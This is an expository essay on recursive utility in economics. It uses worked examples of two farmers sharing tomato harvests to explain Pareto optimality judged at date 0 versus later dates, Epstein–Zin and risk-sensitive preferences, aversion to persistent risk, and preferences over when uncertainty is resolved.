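# Recursive Preferences and the Evaluation of Risk at the First Date Only

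## What it means to judge a risky stream at one date

Under a recursive preference, an agent's valuation of a stream of income or consumption at each date depends on what the agent consumes then and on the valuations the agent may hold at the next date. Economists use such preferences to study how several agents might divide a risky income among themselves, as households do when they insure each other or companies do when they share losses. Usually they judge a division by the agents' valuations at the first date, before any uncertainty is resolved. Tam, Ghossoub and Pesenti (2026), in *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies*, call this myopic and propose to judge at every date instead. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what judging the division again at a later date is meant to detect.

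### Two farmers and an event tree

Two farmers, Ruth and Omar, plan at date 0 for two seasons, date 1 and date 2. Each season is equally likely to be wet or dry, regardless of the season before. Ruth's hillside does well in wet seasons, when Omar's land on the valley floor floods. In a wet season Ruth picks 9 crates of tomatoes and Omar picks 1. In a dry season these amounts are reversed. Tomatoes spoil, so neither farmer can save any for the next season.

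The possibilities form an event tree. It starts at one point, or node, at date 0 and splits into two branches, wet and dry. Each branch splits again, so there are two nodes at date 1 and four at date 2. Kubler (2005), in *Notes on asset pricing in discrete time*, treats a node as a finite history of shocks, so only one path leads to each node. "Wet, then dry" and "dry, then dry" are therefore different nodes, even though the second harvest is the same in both.

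The continuation at a node is the part of a stream after that node. If Ruth lives off her own land and the first season is wet, her continuation is 9 crates or 1 crate with equal chance. The branches that follow a dry first season are excluded because they can no longer happen.

Each farmer's endowment is the crop that farmer grows. An allocation divides the total crop at every node. The total here is always 10 crates, so an allocation is six pairs of numbers that each add up to 10. The standard model with many consumers has the same constraint. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Competitive Equilibria with Arrow Securities*, total consumption may not exceed the total endowment at any date after any history. "Everyone keeps what they grow" and "split evenly whatever the weather" are both allocations. In either case, the farmers decide at date 0 how to divide the crop at all six nodes.

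### One function for two dislikes

To compare allocations, Ruth needs a way to value a gamble. Her utility function, u(c) = √c, measures how well off she is with c crates. Her harvest in any one season gives her a utility of √9 = 3 or √1 = 1. The average is 2, which is also the utility of 4 crates for sure. So 4 crates is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount that she values as much as the gamble. Her average harvest is 5 crates, so the risk makes the harvest worth one crate less to her than its average. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, like the certainty equivalent because it measures the effect of risk in units of consumption.

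Most of economics extends this to many dates by adding up. The additive model values a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on as

U = E₀[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …]

where E₀ is the expectation at date 0 and β, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later dates. Spelled out on the tree: take u of the consumption at each node, multiply by the probability of that node and by β once for every date that separates it from date 0, and sum over all the nodes. Behaviour then depends on β, the probabilities and u, and on nothing else. (In what follows β is 1, to keep the arithmetic short, and nobody eats anything at date 0.)

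The drawback of using one function, u, for both risk and time is that it ties Ruth's attitudes to the two together. She values "9 or 1, on the toss of a coin" the same as 4 crates for sure. If she instead gets a certain 9 crates in the first season and a certain 1 in the second, her utilities add up to 3 + 1 = 4, the same as from a steady 4 crates a season. Replacing the square root with the logarithm makes her more averse to risk and lowers the certainty equivalent of the coin toss to 3 crates. It also lowers the steady ration she would accept in place of 9-then-1 to 3 crates. With β at 1, no choice of u changes one figure without changing the other.

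But aversion to risk and aversion to uneven consumption over time are different attitudes. Epstein, in *Behavior under risk*, says that the first concerns variation across states of the world at a given time, and the second concerns variation across time when there is no risk. For the common family u(c) = c^ρ/ρ, the usual measure of relative risk aversion is 1 − ρ, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily someone shifts consumption between dates, is 1/(1 − ρ), so each is the inverse of the other by construction. Epstein allows that some economists might guess that people who dislike one kind of variation tend to dislike the other, but replies that nobody can test this guess with a model that assumes it. A theorist who makes u more concave to study how extra risk aversion affects saving or asset prices also changes the agent's attitude to uneven consumption,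 and cannot tell which change produced the result. Separating the two attitudes was a main motive for recursive utility, which uses one function to combine dates and another to value risk.

### Efficient, by whose valuation and when

An allocation is Pareto optimal if no feasible change makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Keeping one's own crop is not Pareto optimal by the farmers' valuations at date 0. It gives each farmer an expected utility of 2 per season, or 4 in total, while an even split of the same tomatoes gives each √5 ≈ 2.24 per season, or 4.47 in total.

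The even split is Pareto optimal, and so is giving Ruth 7 crates and Omar 3 at every node. The optimal allocations here are exactly those that give Ruth the same amount at every node. Backus and colleagues give a more general result for a single risky date. If two agents have the same certainty equivalent function, and doubling all outcomes doubles the certainty equivalent, each agent takes a fixed fraction of the total in every state. If they have power utility functions and differ only in how much they dislike risk, the less risk-averse one bears a disproportionate share of the risk.

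A Pareto optimal allocation need not be fair. Giving Ruth ten crates and Omar none is also Pareto optimal. Economists can exclude such cases by also requiring an allocation to be individually rational, which means that no agent is worse off than with their own endowment. Each farmer can get the equivalent of 4 sure crates a season by refusing to trade, so the range narrows to constant splits that give Ruth between 4 and 6 crates. Tam and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of Pareto optimality, but many textbooks treat it separately, which matters when comparing results.

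All of these verdicts come from date 0, which leaves open whether the farmers' allocation must also pass a test at each later node. The practice of judging only at date 0 comes from general equilibrium theory, the theory of how all markets clear together. As Kubler recounts, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu brought time and uncertainty into that theory by relabelling goods, so that a tomato tomorrow if it rains counts as a different good from a tomato tomorrow if the sun shines. After the relabelling, Ruth and Omar live in a timeless economy with six goods, one for each node at which there is a harvest, and an economist has only one moment at which to judge it.

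Tam and colleagues, writing in March 2026, report the same practice throughout the literature on dynamic allocation, where they say economists define Pareto efficiency by preferences at time 0, with future streams "first discounted to time 0, and then evaluated". They describe this criterion as motivated by existing work on recursive preferences and contrast it with one that uses the agents' valuations at all dates together. The quoted description does not quite fit recursive utility, because a recursive agent's value at date 0 already contains that agent's values at later nodes. This is a large part of why one test at date 0 has seemed sufficient.

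The word "myopic" can mislead here, because a date-0 judgement counts all future payoffs. The "present" in such a judgement is the date of planning. Ruth's 4.47 includes the date-2 crates at every node where she might receive them, discounted according to her own impatience. But a planner at date 0 does not separately check how Ruth and Omar will value the rest of the plan once they reach a later node.

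Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) had already addressed the question of timing in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, which studies economies where people lack some of the relevant information. They compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when welfare is evaluated and whether people's incentives are taken into account. In one of their examples, the individuals may unanimously reject a decision rule that is efficient given their incentives. Ruth and Omar see the same weather and know each other's harvests, so the example does not apply to them directly, but it suggests that calling a rule "efficient" is incomplete without specifying when welfare is evaluated.

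### What a later test could check

Suppose someone revisits the farmers' plan after the first season. They might have at least three different complaints, and an allocation can be open to one of them but not the others.

Ruth may no longer want the plan, even though nothing has surprised her. Backus and colleagues discuss an agent who values a stream from date t onwards as

u(cₜ) + δβu(cₜ₊₁) + δβ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …

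with δ below 1, so that everything later than today takes an extra cut. Let δ be one half, and offer Ruth two sure streams: 1 crate at date 1 and 16 at date 2, or 9 crates at date 1 and 1 at date 2. At date 0 both seasons lie in the future, the cut applies to both, and she prefers to wait for the 16 crates (2.5 against 2). When date 1 arrives the cut applies only to date 2, and now she wants the 9 crates (3.5 against 3).

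Preferences that rule out such reversals are dynamically consistent. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, define this condition on a tree. If two plans differ only from one particular node onwards and the agent prefers one of them beforehand, the agent must still prefer it on reaching that node. The additive model with an ordinary discount factor satisfies this condition. Other models do too, which matters for recursive preferences in general. Chew and Epstein (1989), who date the concern with consistency to a 1956 paper by Robert Strotz, cite a proof by Johnsen and Donaldson that consistency alone does not imply expected utility.

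A plan can also be wasteful at a node even when no one's tastes change. Suppose the farmers agree to split evenly, except that after a wet first season each keeps their own crop in the second. At the wet node of date 1, each then faces a coin toss between 9 crates and 1, which each values the same as 4 for certain, when both could have 5 for certain. In the additive model, this plan would already fail the date-0 test, so a second test would find nothing new. Splitting evenly at the wet node raises each farmer's expected utility for the second season by about 0.24 at that node, and by about 0.12 at date 0 because the node has probability one half. This reasoning assumes that an improvement at a later node always raises the value at date 0, which isn't true of every way of valuing risk.

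A farmer may also wish she had kept her endowment. Suppose the two farmers again agree to the even split, and the first season is wet. Ruth has picked 9 crates and owes Omar 4 of them under the insurance she agreed to. If she honours the agreement in both seasons, her utility is 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47. If she leaves and lives off her own land, she gets 3 now and an expected 2 next season, for a total of 5, so she would rather leave. Her tastes have not changed, since at date 0 she would also have preferred a plan that gave her more crates in wet seasons and no fewer in dry ones. The even split wastes nothing either, because any change that gives her more at this node gives Omar less.

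Ruth's answer also depends on exactly when she makes the comparison. Once the 4 crates are on Omar's cart, she has only the second season left to compare. The agreement is then worth 2.24 to her and her own field 2, so she stays. Tam and colleagues use this later moment when they require individual rationality at every date. At each date, they compare the valuations of what is still to come, starting with the next payment. The even split passes under that timing, even though Ruth would have refused to hand over the crates.

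## How recursive utility values today through tomorrow

When Ruth reconsiders the farmers' agreement after the first season, she puts a value on what is still to come. Under a recursive preference, she already needs that value at date 0, so she starts at the last date and works backwards. She needs one rule for combining today with tomorrow and another for handling uncertainty about tomorrow. Economists worked out the first rule for a world without risk and added the second nearly twenty years later.

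### Koopmans' conditions

People usually want good things sooner rather than later. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked whether this impatience must be assumed. He showed that a few postulates about how an agent ranks consumption programmes with an infinite future imply it, at least for certain broad classes of programmes. The same postulates restrict the form of the utility function, and later work on recursive utility builds on that restriction.

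Backus and colleagues derive the form from three conditions on a utility function U(c₀, c₁, c₂, …).

- History independence: the agent's ranking of streams that start tomorrow does not depend on earlier consumption. If Ruth prefers "4 crates, then 4" to "9, then 1" after a lean day, she also prefers it after a feast. One number can then stand for the whole future.
- Future independence: the ranking of what the agent might consume today does not depend on what comes later. With tomatoes as the only good this holds trivially. With tomatoes and bread, it means that tomorrow's menu cannot change which basket Ruth prefers today, so one number, u(c₀), can stand for today's basket.
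- Stationarity: preferences are the same at all dates. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Ruth violated this condition when everything later than today took an extra cut.

Together the conditions give

U = V[u(c), U′]

where U′ is the utility of the stream that starts tomorrow. The function V is the time aggregator.

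Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, give a short proof that U = V[u, U′], where u depends only on today's consumption and U′ is the utility of the future that follows. The proof fixes any future as a benchmark and defines u(z) as the utility of consuming z today and the benchmark afterwards. If two amounts today are equally good when the benchmark follows, independence makes them equally good when any other future follows, so u(z) captures everything that matters about today. If two futures are equally good, stationarity keeps them equally good when the same day precedes both, so U′ captures everything that matters about the future. Becker and Boyd also require that today's consumption sometimes makes a difference. This excludes an agent who cares only about average consumption over an infinite future, who satisfies the equation trivially with V[u, U′] = U′.

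The additive model, V = u + βU′, is one case. An agent who judges a stream by its worst day has V = min(c, U′), since the worst day overall is either today or the worst of the days to come. In Hirofumi Uzawa's version, V = u + β(u)U′, the discount factor depends on how well off the agent is today. Becker and Boyd explain that economists wanted this flexibility because, with a constant discount factor, a consumer who faces a fixed interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit unless the rate exactly matches the consumer's impatience. If impatience rises with consumption, saving can stabilize.

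In applied work, economists usually choose V first and derive U from it. This is easy when there is a last date, because the calculation can start there. With an infinite future, U appears on both sides of the equation, and several functions may solve it. Becker and Boyd report Peter Streufert's condition for a unique solution. Roughly, it must make almost no difference whether the agent gets everything or nothing after some very distant date.

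### A certainty equivalent for tomorrow

Once tomorrow is uncertain, U′ takes a different value at each of the next nodes, while V has room for only one number. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents who care when uncertainty resolves. Backus and colleagues write the class of preferences that grew out of this work as

Uₜ = V[uₜ, μₜ(Uₜ₊₁)]

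where μₜ is a certainty equivalent, computed with the probabilities that apply at the current node. At each node, the agent lists the utilities of the next nodes, reduces them to one sure utility with μ, and combines that with today's utility through V.

Kreps and Porteus used a finite number of dates and an expected-utility certainty equivalent, μ(U) = h⁻¹(E[h(U)]) for some increasing function h. This has the same structure as Ruth's calculation that "9 crates or 1" is worth 4, but the gamble is now over utility for the rest of her life. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, extended the structure to an infinite horizon and allowed certainty equivalents that violate expected utility. Epstein requires only that a sure thing be its own certainty equivalent and that shifting probability towards better outcomes raise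 μ.

One such certainty equivalent, due to Faruk Gul, gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes, meaning those below the certainty equivalent. Suppose Ruth keeps her square-root utility but gives disappointing outcomes double weight. In the toss between 9 crates and 1, she treats the bad outcome as if its chance were two thirds. Her average utility falls from 2 to 5/3, and the toss is worth about 2.8 crates to her instead of 4.

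Since μₜ covers only the branches ahead, Ruth's value after a wet season cannot depend on what she would have had after a dry one, which is a substantive assumption about people. Epstein concedes that such a dependence would not be irrational, because people do feel relief or disappointment about what might have happened. He excludes it to make the models more tractable and their predictions sharper.

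### Why the order matters

In the formula, the agent deals with risk first and combines dates second. The opposite order looks just as natural:

Uₜ = μₜ[V(uₜ, Uₜ₊₁)]

Backus and colleagues warn that this version makes preferences dynamically inconsistent unless it reduces to the additive model. A single coin toss can show the inconsistency. Let V add up crates, and let Ruth's certainty equivalent for a fair toss be the geometric mean, so that "9 or 1" is worth √(9 × 1) = 3. She has 10 crates to eat today and must choose between 4 sure crates tomorrow and the toss.

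If she deals with risk first, the sure option is worth 10 + 4 = 14 and the toss 10 + 3 = 13, so she takes the sure crates. If she combines dates first, the toss becomes a gamble between totals of 19 and 11. That is worth √209 ≈ 14.5, and she takes the toss. Now she eats her 10 crates, and someone asks her again before the coin falls. Only tomorrow is left, the comparison is 4 against 3, and she wants the sure crates after all. The 10 crates had cushioned the gamble, and the cushion disappeared when she ate them. (Asking her only after the toss would not expose the problem, because by then she has no risk left to evaluate. With an exponential certainty equivalent and no discounting the problem does not arise at all, since both orders give the same number.)

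Ruth might avoid the reversal by continuing to count crates she has already eaten. Epstein examines this approach, which keeps expected utility and applies a concave function to the discounted sum over a whole lifetime. Unless that function is exponential, her attitude to risk then depends on the past. Oddly, a small change in what she ate at the first date affects her attitude to a gamble today more than the same change yesterday would, because early consumption is discounted least.

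In 1978 Selden and Stux proposed another order, which first takes the certainty equivalent of consumption at each date separately, as seen from date 0, and then discounts and adds the utilities of those sure amounts. This also separates risk from time, but it can lead a person to reverse her plan at a later node. Suppose Ruth averages crates across states at each date and has square-root utility over time, with β = 1. After a dry first season she gets 16 crates and then nothing. For the wet branch she can choose "4, then 4" or "0, then 9". At date 0 the first choice gives averages of 10 and 2 crates, for a utility of 4.58, and the second gives 8 and 4.5, for 4.95, so she plans on "0, then 9". If the season turns out wet and she values the remaining stream afresh, she prefers "4, then 4", which has a utility of 4, to "0, then 9", which has a utility of 3.

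She could stick to her plan, but then her choice in a wet year would depend on the 16 crates she would have had in a dry one. Epstein notes that applied studies of this form let tastes change as risk resolves and assume that the agent ignores the resulting inconsistency. Kubler and colleagues view the Selden–Stux form more favourably, and derive conditions under which it is consistent, separates time preferences from risk preferences, and leaves the agent indifferent to when uncertainty resolves.

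### Different numbers for time and risk

The best-known version of recursive utility uses powers for both ingredients:

Uₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β μₜ(Uₜ₊₁)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with μₜ(Uₜ₊₁) = [Eₜ(Uₜ₊₁^α)]^(1/α)

Both ρ and α are below 1, and logarithms take over where either is zero. The parameters have different jobs:

| Parameter | What it governs |
| --- | --- |
| β | Patience: the weight on the future relative to today |
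| ρ | Willingness to shift consumption between dates; the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/(1 − ρ) |
| α | Attitude to risk; relative risk aversion is 1 − α |

The weights 1 − β and β add up to one, so a constant stream of c crates has utility c, and utility is in the same units as consumption. If ρ = α, the agent has the same preferences as in the additive model.

Recursive utility lets Ruth become more averse to a coin toss without also becoming more averse to a sure but uneven harvest, which the additive model did not allow. With two seasons remaining, β = ½ and ρ = ½, a sure 9 crates followed by a sure 1 is worth (½ × 3 + ½ × 1)² = 4 crates to her, whatever α is. The toss between 9 and 1 is also worth 4 crates if α = ½, but only 1.8 if α = −1. In *Recursive Preferences*, Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005) note that, in general, only V matters when there is no risk, and only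 μ matters for a gamble at a single date. Epstein adds that if two agents share the same V and one has a lower μ for every gamble, that agent is also more risk averse over whole consumption programmes.

The separation is incomplete, because α and ρ together also determine whether the agent wants to learn about the future early.

### Risk-sensitive utility

A second common form keeps the additive way of combining dates and changes only how the agent treats risk. Anderson (2004), in *The dynamics of risk-sensitive allocations*, uses the version due to Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent:

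Uₜ = u(cₜ) + (β/σ) log Eₜ[exp(σUₜ₊₁)]

The certainty equivalent is μ(U) = (1/σ) log E[exp(σU)]. When σ is negative, the agent dislikes risk in future utility, in addition to any dislike of risky consumption due to the curvature of u. As σ approaches zero, μ approaches the ordinary expectation and the formula becomes the additive model. The size of σ means little on its own. Anderson shows that dividing u by a positive number and multiplying σ by the same number leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. In the additive model, rescaling u alone never changes preferences.

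Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, found another difference between the two families. They call a preference monotone if the agent never chooses one option when another would be preferable in every state of the world. Risk-sensitive preferences are monotone, but several of the models that Epstein and Zin suggested are not.

A preference can fail this test. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether Ruth's utility tomorrow will be 9 or 1, her certainty equivalent μ is the geometric mean, and she does not discount. She can give up 1.2 units of utility today to gain 1 unit tomorrow, whatever the result of the toss. If she knew the result, she would refuse, since 1 is less than 1.2. Without knowing it, she accepts, because μ rises from 3 to √(10 × 2) ≈ 4.5, a gain of about 1.5. This can't happen with the exponential form, where one more unit in every state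 raises μ by exactly one unit. Ruth's preference does satisfy a weaker requirement, that an improvement at any single node raises the value at date 0.

### Two tosses or one

In practice, recursive utility differs from the additive model mainly when luck persists across periods. Anderson discusses two gambles that several earlier writers had used. In the first, a coin toss each period decides whether the agent consumes 10 units or 1. In the second, a single toss decides for all periods.

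A two-season version can be computed by hand. Let u be the natural logarithm, β = 0.9 and σ = −1. Ruth eats 1 crate at date 0, which gives a utility of log 1 = 0. She then gets either 10 crates or 1 at date 1, and again at date 2. Nothing after date 2 counts.

Suppose each season has its own toss and she sees the result only when she is paid. The steps run backwards:

1. At date 2 her utility is log 10 ≈ 2.303 or 0.
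2. Seen from date 1, exp(−U) is 0.1 or 1, with an average of 0.55. The certainty equivalent is −log 0.55 ≈ 0.598, and discounting reduces it to 0.538.
3. Her total at date 1 is therefore 2.303 + 0.538 = 2.841 after a good first toss and 0.538 after a bad one.
4. Seen from date 0, exp(−U) averages about 0.321. The certainty equivalent is 1.136, and discounting gives 1.022.

Now one toss at date 1 fixes both payoffs. After a good toss she knows she will get 10 crates twice, so her value at date 1 is 2.303 + 0.9 × 2.303 = 4.375. After a bad toss it is 0. The average of exp(−U) is 0.506, the certainty equivalent is 0.681, and the value at date 0 is 0.613.

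Under the additive model, both gambles are worth 1.151 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 1.969, where 1.151 is the average utility in a single season. The two values must be equal because the expectation of a sum depends only on the chances at each date, which are 50–50 in both gambles, and not on whether good seasons come together.

Whether each season has its own toss or one toss decides both makes a large difference to Ruth, who is risk-sensitive. With separate tosses, she still has an even chance of a good second season after a bad first one, so she gets two bad seasons only a quarter of the time. With one toss, she gets them half the time. The separate tosses are worth the same to her as a steady 1.82 crates of food a season, and the single toss the same as a steady 1.43.

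The preference depends on the sign of σ. At σ = +1 the ranking reverses, with the single toss worth 3.325 and the separate tosses 2.915. Anderson assumes that σ is never positive. He claims only that a theory of preferences should not require indifference between the two, not that everyone must dislike the single toss.

The single toss concentrates the risk, but it also tells Ruth her whole future at date 1. Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, separate the two effects with a third programme, in which independent tosses decide each period's consumption but the agent learns all the results at the start. This programme is worth 1.055 to Ruth, so knowing early adds only 0.033 to the value of separate tosses, while tying the two payoffs together subtracts 0.442. Duffie and Epstein see reasons for ranking either the tied or the independent payoffs higher. Independent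 tosses diversify the risk, but someone who dislikes ups and downs in themselves might prefer payoffs that at least stay the same.

### Aversion to persistence

Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, calls it a strong assumption that an agent with additive utility is indifferent to how risk is spread over time, since a consumer may plausibly find persistent shocks worse than uncorrelated ones. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, states this dislike of persistent shocks as an axiom.

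The axiom relies on an ordering of gambles by persistence. In the starting gamble, consumption at dates 1 and 2 is independent and has the same distribution at both dates. The gamble becomes more correlated each time the probability that consumption at date 2 repeats its date-1 level rises and the probability that it switches falls, with the date-1 probabilities unchanged. An agent is correlation averse if they always weakly prefer the independent gamble to a correlated one, and a correlated gamble to a more correlated one.

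Ruth's gambles fit this pattern. If the second payoff repeats the first with probability ¾, the value lies between her two earlier figures:

| Chance that the second payoff repeats the first | Risk-sensitive value | Equivalent steady ration | Additive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ (separate tosses) | 1.022 | 1.82 crates | 1.969 |
| ¾ | 0.790 | 1.59 crates | 1.969 |
| 1 (one toss) | 0.613 | 1.43 crates | 1.969 |

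Stanca measures the aversion by a persistence premium, the share of consumption that an agent would give up to remove all persistence. Ruth would give up about 13 percent of each payoff in the middle case and about 21 percent when a single toss decides everything.

Stanca writes the recursion as V = u(c) + βφ⁻¹(E[φ(V′)]), where V now stands for utility itself and φ captures the attitude to risk. An agent who likes early information has a reason to prefer persistent consumption, because today's consumption is then more informative about tomorrow's. For functions φ that produce a liking for early information at every discount factor, Stanca proves that all the resulting preferences are correlation averse exactly when φ is concave and its relative risk aversion never falls as utility rises. The second condition matters because persistence also increases risk. When good luck repeats, the utility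 that depends on the first toss grows from z to (1 + β)z, and an agent whose relative risk aversion fell quickly enough over that range might accept the larger risk to get the information. The Epstein–Zin and risk-sensitive forms that Stanca studies both meet the condition.

The aversion can also come from doubt about the odds. Stanca shows that, under a slightly stronger condition, the agent behaves as if searching for the worst probability distribution, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the given one. After allowing for the penalty, the worst distribution gives the good outcome a chance of about 1.2 percent in Ruth's single toss and about 9 percent in each of the separate tosses. Persistence makes a mistake about one coin's odds much more harmful, so the agent acts as if those odds were worse.

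Stanca cites experiments by Miao and Zhong and by Andersen and colleagues that give some support for a related aversion, to gambles that repeat rather than offset each other when the timing of information is the same. But Stanca also finds that the standard parameter values in macroeconomic finance imply an unreasonably high persistence premium, and attributes this to the Epstein–Zin form, which does not fully separate risk aversion from the preference for early information. Adding a parameter to φ partly separates the two and allows a similar aversion to persistence with lower risk aversion.

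### Continuous time

Financial models often let prices and consumption change continuously. Duffie and Epstein adapt recursive utility to this setting and call the result stochastic differential utility. When information arrives through Brownian motion, a continuous random process without jumps, utility at time t solves

Vₜ = Eₜ[∫ₜᵀ f(cₛ, Vₛ) ds]

where T is the final date. The function f plays the role of the aggregator, and it depends on utility Vₛ as well as consumption. The equation therefore defines V partly through its own future values, as the discrete recursion does. If f(c, v) = u(c) − bv, with b a constant rate of discount, the solution is ordinary discounted expected utility.

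This equation contains no certainty equivalent, although the agent may be very averse to risk. Duffie and Epstein begin with a version in which the expected change in utility includes a separate term for its variance. The variance is enough because utility can move only slightly over a very short interval, and a smooth certainty equivalent responds to such a small risk through the variance alone. Duffie and Epstein then change the scale on which they measure utility so that f absorbs the variance term.

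In such a setting, many certainty equivalents that violate expected utility imply exactly the same behaviour as ones that satisfy it, so researchers cannot use price data to test one against the other. The result covers smooth certainty equivalents, but not Gul's, which has a kink at certainty. Epstein suggests that even in discrete data, there may be little to gain from replacing one smooth certainty equivalent with another when consumption varies as little from period to period as US aggregate consumption does.

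Duffie and Epstein were also responding to earlier theories of continuous-time markets, which checked only at the initial date that each agent's choices were optimal. These theories seemed to allow almost any preferences, but Duffie and Epstein call this generality "somewhat illusory", because agents with inconsistent preferences might later want to abandon their choices. Recursive preferences are dynamically consistent, so an agent who chose the best available plan at the start has no reason to drop it when new information arrives.

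## Why recursive utility cares when uncertainty is resolved

Ruth values her two separate coin tosses at 1.055 if she learns both results at date 1, instead of 1.022. Either way she eats 10 crates or 1 at each date, with the same probabilities. She can't use the early news, because she can't store tomatoes or change what she will get. With additive utility, learning early would not change the value. With most recursive preferences it does, and economists disagree about whether this reflects something real in people or is a defect of the model.

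### Discounting before or after the toss

The figure of 1.022 came from working backwards through two dates. If Ruth learns both results at date 1, all the uncertainty lies in a single step, with four equally likely outcomes:

| Crates at dates 1 and 2 | Utility at date 1, U | exp(−U) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, then 10 | 4.375 | 0.013 |
| 10, then 1 | 2.303 | 0.100 |
| 1, then 10 | 2.072 | 0.126 |
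| 1, then 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column averages 0.310, so the certainty equivalent is −log 0.310 ≈ 1.172, and discounting it once gives 1.055.

The whole difference comes from the second toss. If Ruth sees it at date 2, she faces a gamble between utilities of 2.303 and 0, which she values at 0.598 and discounts to 0.538. If she sees it at date 1, the crates are still a season away, so she first discounts their utility. The gamble is then between 2.072 and 0, and she values it at 0.575. Her dislike of a gamble grows faster than its stakes, so she values this one more highly when she discounts the stakes before evaluating the risk. If β were 1, she would not discount, and the two values would be equal.

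In the constant-elasticity form, the answer depends on α, which governs risk, and ρ, which governs time. Suppose the agent consumes a sure amount c at date 1, and a toss decides the utility z from date 2 onwards. Seen from just before date 1, the two plans are worth

Late news: [(1 − β)c^ρ + β(E[z^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

Early news: (E[((1 − β)c^ρ + βz^ρ)^(α/ρ)])^(1/α)

To compare them, let x = z^α and g(x) = [(1 − β)c^ρ + βx^(ρ/α)]^(α/ρ). Late news is then worth g(E[x])^(1/α), and early news is worth E[g(x)]^(1/α). E[g(x)] is larger than g(E[x]) when g is convex (ρ/α > 1) and smaller when g is concave (ρ/α < 1). If α is positive, the agent therefore prefers early news when ρ/α > 1, which means α < ρ. If α is negative, the power 1/α reverses the order, so the agent prefers early news when ρ/α < 1. Multiplying both sides by the negative α reverses the inequality, so this condition is also α < ρ.

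Epstein uses the same method for any certainty equivalent of the expected-utility form. He rescales utility so that the certainty equivalent becomes a plain average, then checks the curvature of the rescaled time aggregator. Early news is better if the aggregator is convex, and late news is better if it is concave.

Since relative risk aversion is 1 − α and the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1 − ρ, people want early news when they dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption. Suppose Ruth gets 4 sure crates at date 1 and then 9 or 1 at date 2, with β and ρ both ½:

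| α | Value if she sees the toss at date 2 | Value if she sees it at date 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2.79 crates | 3.31 crates |
| ½ (equal to ρ) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 (the limit, no aversion to risk) | 4.49 | 4.25 |

### What the recursion gives up

Suppose a ticket gives Ruth an even chance of entering a draw, and half of those who enter win. Her overall chance of winning is one in four. An agent satisfies reduction of compound lotteries if they are indifferent between a gamble with several stages and a single-stage gamble with the same overall odds. Ruth violates this if she cares when the draw takes place.

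The violation is hard to avoid. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, studied reduction, dynamic consistency, and indifference to branches that did not occur, often called consequentialism. Lapied and Toquebeuf (2007), in *Consistent Dynamice Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, state the result: if reduction and consequentialism both hold, dynamic consistency is equivalent to the independence axiom. Independence, the central assumption of expected utility, requires that if Ruth prefers gamble F to gamble G, she also prefers "F with probability p, otherwise H" to "G with probability p, otherwise H", whatever H is.

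The reasoning from the three properties to independence is short:

1. By reduction, Ruth can treat each mixture as a gamble in two stages. With probability p she reaches a node where she faces F (or G), and otherwise she gets H.
2. By dynamic consistency, she ranks the two mixtures beforehand as she would rank F and G on reaching that node.
3. At the node, H can no longer happen. If she ignores branches that did not occur, she ranks F and G as if H had never been possible.

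So she ranks the mixtures in the same order as F and G themselves. Anyone who departs from expected utility must therefore give up one of the three. Mark Machina gives up indifference to branches that did not occur, and other economists give up consistency. Recursive utility keeps both and gives up reduction.

Ruth's disappointment-averse preference, which gives double weight to outcomes below the certainty equivalent, violates reduction even when no time passes. Suppose heads gives her 9 crates and tails sends her to a second toss for 9 or 1, so that her overall chance of getting 9 is three in four. As a single gamble, this is worth 4.84 crates to her. If she works backwards through the two stages, it is worth only 4.46, because she can be disappointed twice. If her certainty equivalent had the expected-utility form, she would value two tosses in quick succession the same as the equivalent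 single gamble, and would violate reduction only when consumption or discounting came between them.

The same trade-off appears when nobody knows the probabilities. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker found that a consistent agent could depart from expected utility in the last stage of a decision, while Paolo Ghirardato found that such an agent could not depart from it at any stage. Lapied and Toquebeuf trace the conflict to Ghirardato's additional assumption that the agent does not care when uncertainty is resolved.

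Whether reduction is a requirement of rationality depends on what happens between the stages. Epstein finds it appealing when a decision is over quickly, or when the stages exist only in the description of the problem. Over months or years, an anxious person might want to learn the outcome early, while someone else might want to keep hoping. He suggests the weaker requirement that the timing of resolution should not matter if the agent regards all the possible outcomes as equally good, since there is then nothing to hope for or fear. This requirement still allows many certainty equivalents, including Gul's.

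### What early news would be worth

Even if it is reasonable to want early news, it may not be reasonable to give up much consumption for it. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) defines the timing premium as the largest share of consumption, now and at every later date, that an agent would give up to have all risk resolved next period. For Ruth's two risk-sensitive tosses, the premium is about 1.2 percent.

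They calculated the premium for models that financial economists had fitted to asset prices. In the long-run risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, expected consumption growth drifts slowly, so a small shock today affects consumption for years. When the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1 and volatility is constant, the premium has a closed form:

π = 1 − exp[(α/2) × β²s²/(1 − β²) × (1 + k²β²/(1 − βa)²)]

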